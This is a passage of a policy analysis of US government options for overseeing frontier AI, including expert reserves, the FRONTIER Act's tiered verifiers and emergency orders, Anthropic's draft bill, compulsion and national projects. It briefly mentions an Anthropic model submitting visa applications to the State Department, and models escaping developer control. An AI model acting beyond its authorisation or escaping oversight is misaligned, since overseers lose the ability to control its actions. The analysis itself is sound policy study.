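A government can also lack capacity because its existing staff do not use AI. *The AI Adoption Gap*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that federal agencies are falling behind companies in adopting AI and that the gap could become dangerous. Its proposed remedies address the usual causes: too few technical staff, slow purchasing, and old computer systems with badly organised data.

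The argument for using AI inside government has three parts. If companies and criminals work much faster with AI, officials who do not use it may be unable to respond to a serious threat. Elected governments may also lose the ability to supervise organisations that have become far more capable than they are. And an agency that has put off using AI may rush to adopt it in a crisis, without time to test it.

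Forethought is equally worried about agencies moving too quickly, because they could deploy unsafe systems or come to depend on a supplier that manipulates them. It therefore prefers measures that help with both problems, such as hiring technical staff and strengthening cybersecurity. It also wants people outside government to prepare for failure, for example by forming "emergency teams" of experts who could join an agency at short notice.

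The rapid growth of GenAI.mil is only a partial counterexample, because Forethought is concerned with whether officials can do more with AI. The third part of the argument looks strongest after 2026. The government had no agreed way to judge Mythos when Anthropic announced it. Within three months, the government had written an order, imposed export controls and then withdrawn them.

### The Strategic Reserve and faster hiring

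In NSPM-11, Trump told the Office of Personnel Management to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside experts whom the government vets in advance and calls on when needed. Seven months earlier, LawAI had proposed a similar reserve whose members would train together regularly and have pay and job protection like those of military reservists.

Vetting people in advance would remove the longest delay, but it would not help much unless the reservists had also trained with the agencies they were joining. LawAI suggested basing the reserve in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. The personnel office has experience hiring people but does not handle emergencies, so another agency would have to direct the reservists. The government has not announced how many people have joined.

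For experts who are not in a reserve, LawAI examined three existing ways to hire quickly.

| Route | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the expert's employer can share the cost | Excludes people from profit-making companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to company employees | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | The employer cannot share the cost |

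It recommended that Congress create a new route for AI security experts, or that the personnel office set up a special Schedule A category, which would not need a new law. Congress could also open the first route to companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

The government already has a larger programme for ordinary technical jobs, the US Tech Force, which works with technology companies to speed up the use of AI across government (Johnivan, 2025, *Trump's New Tech Force to Consist of 'Elite Corps of Engineers'*). At its launch, it aimed to recruit about 1,000 people for two years each, at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. In the June order, Trump told the personnel office to use it to hire more cybersecurity staff. Most recruits will be early in their careers, so the programme is better suited to replacing the people CISA lost than to finding someone who has trained a frontier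 model.

### The computing roadmap and the Genesis Mission

NSPM-11 also orders a "compute roadmap", a plan to give the national security agencies enough computing power for advanced AI. The White House science and budget offices lead it, with help from the Energy Department and the Pentagon. Involving the budget office early is sensible, because the plan can't add computing power without funding.

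The Department of Energy is to commission new high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range". Such a range could let an agency try out an AI agent on a copy of a military network, where a failure would do little harm, before using it on the real one. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the range's builders would need to take particular care over how they separated it from the internet.

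The Genesis Mission began earlier, in November 2025, when Trump launched it to combine government data with the work of companies and universities (Beaumont, 2025, *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*). The Department of Energy runs it because its 17 laboratories have large collections of scientific data and the supercomputers to analyse them. In a typical project, a model might suggest new materials, a robotic laboratory would make them, and the results would be used to improve the model.

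Trump's order asked Energy to show a first version working on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. A month after the launch, Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The mission lets the government offer them decades of data from particle accelerators and nuclear research, which few companies have. It also gives government scientists regular practice with frontier models, which the agencies need more than new policy documents. However, most of the work is civilian science, and NSPM-11 only tells Energy to apply it to national security as well.

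### Experts who own shares in the companies

Many of the best-qualified people hold shares or options in the companies whose models the government wants to test. A federal criminal law bars officials, including temporary advisers, from working on matters that would affect their own finances. An OpenAI engineer with shares in the company would have a conflict of interest in helping to decide whether an OpenAI model was dangerous. The engineer would also have a conflict in testing Anthropic's model, because a bad result for a competitor could raise the value of those shares.

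Selling the shares is a poor solution for a short appointment. Permanent officials who must sell can postpone the tax on their gains, but temporary "special government employees", who may serve up to 130 days a year, cannot. An engineer who sold shares that had gained $5 million could owe about $1.2 million in federal tax, but would earn about $45,500 for 60 working days at the top of the ordinary pay scale. LawAI accepts that the rules serve a vital purpose but warns that they will keep people away. Restrictions on later work can also long outlast a brief appointment.

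Agencies can avoid some conflicts of interest by recruiting from places where people hold no shares in AI companies. Federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE already have staff with clearances, and LawAI thinks they would be among the easiest to mobilise. But these centres have fewer people who have built frontier models than AI companies do. Agencies can also grant conflict-of-interest waivers, which are easier to defend if they publish them.

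Whether the government should rely on a developer's own engineers depends on the task. If thieves have stolen a model, the government needs those engineers, who know how it works and want it back as much as officials do. When the government is deciding whether a model is safe to release, the engineers could explain it and help run the tests, while people with no financial interest in the outcome judge the results.

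The government has not kept to that division at the top. The council writing the risk report for the Super Intelligence Force includes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and the investor Marc Andreessen. David Sacks, who lobbied against the first version of the June order, co-chairs the council. Before joining the government, Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen's firm, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI. These people add to the council's knowledge of the industry, but they would gain from a report that found little need for restrictions, so readers will want to know who drafted the section on controlling models.

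The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire have a similar problem, because an auditor who displeases a client may lose the contract. Accountants who audit public companies face the same pressure, and in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board to inspect them and punish bad work. The Super Intelligence Force cannot create a board with such powers without a new law.

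## What a larger government role could look like

In 2026 the US government mostly asked AI companies to cooperate. When it compelled them, it relied on laws that Congress had written for other purposes. Proposals for a larger government role range from requiring companies to file reports to replacing them with a single government project. Most would need a new law, and Congress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

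### A duty to report

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed reporting rules for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. Their bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to write the detailed rules.

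A covered company would have to describe its security measures and list who has access to its model weights. It would have to report a theft of weights or a similar incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of determining that the problem was material. It would also have to certify at least every 90 days that its earlier answers were still accurate.

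The legal basis is simple, because the Pentagon can set conditions for its suppliers. Defence contractors already have to report many computer break-ins within 72 hours. Banks wants the Pentagon to be able to spot insider threats at the companies. Gillibrand told Vincent that the department was moving towards powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place".

The bill would not require a developer that sold only to the public to file anything, even if it trained a more dangerous model than any Pentagon supplier. The sponsors can fairly reply that a condition on defence contracts is easier to pass than a law for the whole industry, and that most leading developers want defence contracts.

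Biden's Executive Order 14110 placed a wider duty on developers, but Trump revoked it. Congress could restore such a duty under its power to regulate interstate commerce. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, whether or not they sell to the government.

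Any such duty depends on what the developer notices. When an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the State Department, a 72-hour rule would have helped only once someone at the company realised what had happened. Still, officials would then have had a right to hear about it, instead of relying on the company to decide when to tell them.

### Officials inside the companies

A few officials with security clearances could work in a developer's building, where they would attend safety meetings and read test results but have no power to give orders. They could hear about a surprising test result the same day. They could also warn the company, for example when the NSA learns that a foreign agency is planning to hack it.

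A developer could agree by contract to have government officials work inside the company, just as several have agreed to testing by CAISI. Placing officials in a company that objected would probably take a new law. Such a law would have good precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and bank regulators have staff who work full-time at the largest banks.

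The main AI bill in the House would give similar access to private inspectors rather than officials. Resident officials would address a common complaint, that the government has too little contact with AI companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, quotes a former researcher who said that government staff are "not even allowed to talk to people at the labs". Harris and Harris argue that Chinese intelligence may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. Generous and colleagues also want closer partnerships between the security agencies and AI companies, although their main concern is getting the best models into defence work.

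Officials who spend years inside a company may start to see things its way, especially if they hope to work there later. In 2009 an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched. Agencies can reduce this risk by rotating officials every few years, as the nuclear regulator does, and by having them report to someone outside the company. Foreign customers would be harder to reassure, because they might assume that any resident official works for the NSA. That is a good reason to send people from a civilian office such as CAISI.

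### Mandatory testing and the FRONTIER Act

The main AI bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan and the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

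| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report serious incidents within 72 hours; publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire a yearly auditor; report regularly on risks from models in internal use |
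| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

A verifier is a private organisation that the Commerce Department licenses. It can see a company's unredacted records, question its staff and examine its systems. It must report to the department and the company at least every six months. It judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

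The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping to develop or release a weapon (including a cyber weapon), committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A verifier that finds such a risk to be imminent must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

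The commerce secretary could then issue an emergency order to stop the company from developing or releasing the model, or even using it internally. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, so the two together could stop a model for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding to renew the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

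No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose more than six weeks of sales to a mistaken order before a judge reviewed it. In return, the bill would make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

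That clause might not have prevented the export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have argued that his reason, the danger from foreign military intelligence, was a different ground. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. That might include an informal request to delay a release, such as the one OpenAI received, but a company would have to be willing to sue over a request it could have refused.

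Aviation is a close precedent for both halves of the bill. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft type at once, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. But the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of that aircraft's certification work. FRONTIER's verifiers would be more independent because they would not be the developers' employees. But only a handful of companies are likely to be in the top tier, so a verifier that lost one as a client could lose most of its income.

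Fathom, a group that supports the bill, replies that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. That threat would give verifiers an incentive to be strict, but officials would need enough expertise to recognise poor work before a disaster exposed it.

The Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

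Critics have sought different changes to the bill. In June a safety group said an early draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That draft would have overridden state AI safety laws for three years, while the July bill would override them with no end date. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests.

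FRONTIER would license verifiers rather than models, so developers would not need permission to release a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a stricter, staged system. Companies would at first have to notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval before starting, as they do for a rocket launch. Regulators could also refuse to authorise a release. The House bill described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) would instead let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

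### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. The draft sets almost the same harm threshold as FRONTIER, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The two differ mainly in who decides whether a model is that dangerous and what they must prove.

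| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary, with court review later | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Who assesses the developer | Verifiers with a government licence | Evaluators that register with the department and certify themselves |
| Whether the department can set standards for them | Yes | No |
| Effect on state AI safety laws | Overrides them | Overrides them, and also stops state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

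Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, a judge in Washington, D.C., would hear the case (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The judge would give no special weight to the views of the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

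Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim thinks the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. But he thinks it handles companies' security, models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research better than FRONTIER does.

*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was now on the defensive. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the draft. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

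Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the company was more afraid of rules the government might enforce against Anthropic than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Federal judges can issue urgent orders within a day, so going to court need not be slow. The harder problem would be proving that a disaster is imminent when the developer has most of the evidence.

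### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The president can already use the Defense Production Act to make companies put defence orders first. In 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a much more ambitious use of the law, in which the president could both compel AI companies to accept government contracts and control the supply of chips and data centres. If the government took enough of the computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model. This would resemble nationalisation, although shareholders would still own the companies.

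Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the law appears to allow this but notes that experts dispute whether it would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. There is a precedent for the doubts in 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the best-known recent supporter of forcing AI companies to cooperate, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026. Federal rules let a company refuse some orders for a product it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could have replied that it was asking for the same model under different contract terms. It is unclear which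 argument a court would accept.

Even if the government successfully ordered a company to hand over a finished model, it could not make researchers produce a good new one, and many of them could easily find other jobs.

### Shares and board seats

In August 2025 the government agreed to take just under 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company, mostly as grants for building chip factories. Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both supported giving taxpayers shares in return for such grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so the stake gave it little new information about the company and little influence over it.

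A special voting share can give a government more power for less money. In June 2025, the US government received a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. Britain has long held similar shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. In an AI company, such a share could let the government veto a sale to a foreign buyer or a decision to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

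Officials could bargain in both American deals because Intel was waiting for its grants and Nippon Steel needed approval for its purchase. To get shares in an AI developer, the government would need either something the company wanted, such as federal land for data centres, or money from Congress to buy the shares. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025. A 10 per cent stake would have cost about $50 billion, compared with the Pentagon's $48.9 billion request for its three main AI items in 2027.

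Even a large shareholder can learn very little about a company's decisions. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it told Microsoft, the company's main investor, only shortly before the public announcement. A board seat would have helped Microsoft learn more. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, to its board in 2024, but he had retired from government and does not represent it on the board.

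A government that owns part of one developer has a reason to treat it leniently and its rivals harshly. A golden share reduces this conflict of interest because it need not entitle the government to any profits. But the president could still use the share's veto to win favours unrelated to security, so the veto should cover only a short, published list of decisions.

### A joint project with allies

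Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs with companies, in shared and heavily guarded facilities. They would start with a pilot project, invest more if it worked and gradually bring in the remaining private projects. Later they might reach agreements with rival countries. Allied governments would need a treaty or similar agreement, and Congress would have to fund the American share.

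The allies would have considerable power over who else could compete. By Belfield's count, between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, but many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. Several of the most important companies are in allied countries, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Countries that joined would get access to those chips.

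Belfield expects such a project to be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than one run by a single country or company. It might also be the only affordable option for most governments. In 2024 Belfield estimated that a training run in 2030 could need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and as much as five gigawatts of electricity, the demand of a city of a million people. The case for sharing would be weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models with far less computing power.

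The F-35 fighter is a useful precedent, because eight allies helped pay for its development and an American company, Lockheed Martin, builds it. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system. An older precedent is more worrying for allies. Britain shared its early atomic research with the United States and sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most cooperation.

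After the export controls of June 2026 cut off British and Canadian users along with everyone else, allies would want firm guarantees of continued access. A joint project could provide them by keeping copies of each model in more than one country. This would make theft easier, so the members would have to agree on security first. Belfield accepts that building such institutions could take years or decades, which makes a joint project a poor way to deal with a model that might appear within a year.

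### A single American project

The most far-reaching proposal is that the government run a single AI project itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all intellectual work. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how to secure a project aimed at superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers who visited data centres with them.

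Their main argument is about theft, because they think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. In their worst case, Chinese spies see that an American company is close to superintelligence, copy its work, sabotage its last steps and let Chinese companies finish first. If that is possible, a faster American company may only help China move faster. A government project could train models in purpose-built facilities and vet everyone who worked there.

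The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Unnamed insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but the public record contains no confirmed theft of that kind. In publicly known cases, Chinese hackers targeted OpenAI staff, and a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets. Harris and Harris withheld some details, so readers cannot judge all of their evidence.

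Despite the secrecy of the original Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb, and the first Soviet test in 1949 used a copy of an American design. A new project would also have to use existing equipment. Harris and Harris warn that American data centres depend on Chinese components that could contain backdoors, and that replacing them would take years. They recommend starting work on secure facilities now, even if the government never launches a full project.

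Congress would have to provide the money and decide whether to buy the AI companies, hire them as contractors or compete with them. Competing looks the least promising because the government lacks the necessary researchers and computers. Hiring the companies as contractors would resemble the Manhattan Project, in which firms such as DuPont built and ran some of the largest plants.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse a new training run. Separate staff would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and both engineers and leaders could call an emergency pause. Engineers would report every few months, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability.

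Bad news would need to reach the top of government quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that the intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the average time for such a message from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These measures might still fail if the people in charge wanted to get around them. With several developers, an official or executive who tried to misuse one company's model would face other companies with similar models. A single project would remove that check, which is why researchers at Forethought have argued that merging the Western developers would probably be a mistake.

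Harris and Harris recognise the danger and want controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group can use the technology unchecked. That is an odd model for their purpose, because the president alone can order a missile launch, even though two officers must act together to carry it out. Supporters of a project could reply that company founders also hold great power and that voters cannot remove them. That is a good reason to supervise the founders, but not to give the president the only frontier model.

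### The seven proposals compared

A government can pay for a technology, know about it, or decide how others develop and use it. The scores below are rough judgements of how much each proposal would add to the government's funding, knowledge and control of AI.

| Proposal | Paying | Knowing | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Almost none | Some | None |
| Officials inside companies | Little | Much | None |
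| Mandatory testing (FRONTIER Act) | Little | Much | Some |
| Defense Production Act | Some | Little | Much |
| Part ownership | Some to much | Little without a board seat | Little without a veto |
| Joint project with allies | Much, but shared | Nearly all | Much, but shared |
| Single American project | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Information would cost the government far less than ownership or control. Officials stationed at AI companies would cost a few salaries, and the government could learn more from them than from a stake worth $50 billion. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, lets officials give powerful orders about models they may not understand. An official who used it without good information could easily repeat the mistake of June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut off some of the NSA's own analysts.

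### One model under three systems

Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0. On day 5, its testers find that the model can break into well-defended networks. The company has a $200 million Pentagon contract, belongs to FRONTIER's top tier, and plans a public release on day 60.

Under the Senate bill on defence contractors, the company might not have to report the discovery at once, because nobody has stolen anything and being good at hacking is not clearly a weakness or worrying behaviour. If the company decided on day 5 that it was one of these, it would have to tell the Pentagon by day 12. Otherwise, it might not report the discovery until its next certification, which could come after the model's release. The Pentagon could decline to use the model, but only the company could delay the release.

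Under FRONTIER, the company's verifier might already be watching the tests. Suppose it decides on day 15 that a public release would create an imminent catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary would hear of this by day 18 and could issue a provisional order that day. That order could last until day 63, and a final order could last until day 153. But if the company agreed to give the model only to banks and software makers at first, the verifier might reasonably decide that the risk was not imminent, and the secretary would then have weaker grounds for an order.

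In a government project with the safeguards Hastings-Woodhouse describes, the board would probably hear on day 5 or during training. It could delay the model for as long as it liked.

| | Senate contractor bill | FRONTIER Act | Single American project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who in government learns | The Pentagon | The commerce secretary | The project's board and auditors |
| When | Day 12, or possibly after release | Day 18 | Day 5 or earlier |
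| Who can delay release | Only the company | The commerce secretary | The board |
| For how long | As long as the company chooses | To day 63, then day 153, with renewals | No fixed limit |

The project is the fastest way to inform officials, but it could take the longest to inform everyone else. Anthropic gave other organisations early access to Mythos so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. Under the project, the NSA would also want to use such weaknesses against foreign networks. The government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose a weakness or keep it secret, but a project that found thousands would greatly strain that process.

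### China's ties with its AI companies

Generous and colleagues write that China already has "a tight integration" between AI companies and its armed forces. They cite China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology. The policy shows what the government wants, but not how far each company has followed it.

The best evidence of close ties in China is of the state's power over companies' decisions. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many AI services to the public, and 302 services had registered by the end of 2024. This is stricter licensing than anything in FRONTIER, but it has a different purpose, since much of the assessment concerns political content.

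The Chinese state also uses special shares. In 2021 a government-backed investor took a 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a board seat. ByteDance owns TikTok and develops large AI models. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, has received money from several Chinese cities' investment funds. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the company, then called Zhipu, because it had allegedly helped modernise China's armed forces.

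DeepSeek fits this picture less well, because a Chinese hedge fund paid for its early work. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was helping China's military and intelligence services, but the government did not publish its evidence. Chinese military units have sought to buy systems that use DeepSeek's models. These attempts do not by themselves show that the company is helping the military, because anyone can download the weights and a contractor could build such a system without DeepSeek's help.

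China's policy on open weights also counts against the idea of a single, tightly run national effort. If the state regarded these models as secret weapons, it probably wouldn't let companies give them away to American users. The Chinese government appears to have more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, but it has not always used that power to keep their technology for itself.

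Close ties between the state and AI companies have not yet given China the lead. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026. American limits on chip exports probably explain much of that gap, so it is weak evidence that state involvement slows companies down. The harm from state involvement is clearer in finance. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped a record share sale by Ant Group, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them. Investors in any Chinese technology company then had to consider the risk of similar intervention.

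### The case for keeping government at a distance

American companies produced the best models in the world without a government plan. Private investors funded several approaches at once and bore the losses when one failed. The agencies can now buy from OpenAI, Google and xAI and switch if one falls behind. If the government had chosen a single approach in 2021, it might have followed the advice of its own commission on AI, which thought the industry relied too much on machine learning.

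Officials have also given companies good reasons to fear new government powers. A federal court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and the June export controls and secret testing framework gave other developers little reason to trust the government. People who want to give the government more power over AI should expect officials like these to use it, including officials from a party they did not vote for.

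AI companies' independence from the government also protects people outside the industry. An independent company can refuse to help with surveillance that is lawful but wrong, and can publish research that embarrasses officials. Foreign hospitals and businesses are more likely to rely on an American model if they think Washington cannot switch it off. A government project could also convince China that the United States was building a weapon, and encourage it to start a larger project of its own.

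Rules can do harm even when officials use them fairly. If a licence takes six months, companies will fix fewer security holes and find fewer medicines while they wait. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new ones can, and may come to like rules that keep competitors out. To avoid this, FRONTIER places its heaviest duties on the largest companies.

This is a strong case against a single national project and broad powers of compulsion, but a weaker one against a duty to report, which leaves companies free to build and sell what they like. Officials can misuse reports too, but Congress can reduce that risk by requiring companies to send the reports to a civilian office that neither buys models nor investigates their developers.

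Distrust of officials is also a poor defence of the arrangements in 2026, because the government was already using its power over AI companies through export letters, private requests and threats to contracts, with few rules about when it had to stop. Someone who distrusts officials may be better off with a law that sets time limits, requires written reasons and lets companies challenge decisions in court than with no law. FRONTIER would do some of this, although its restriction on early court review is hard to defend on those grounds.
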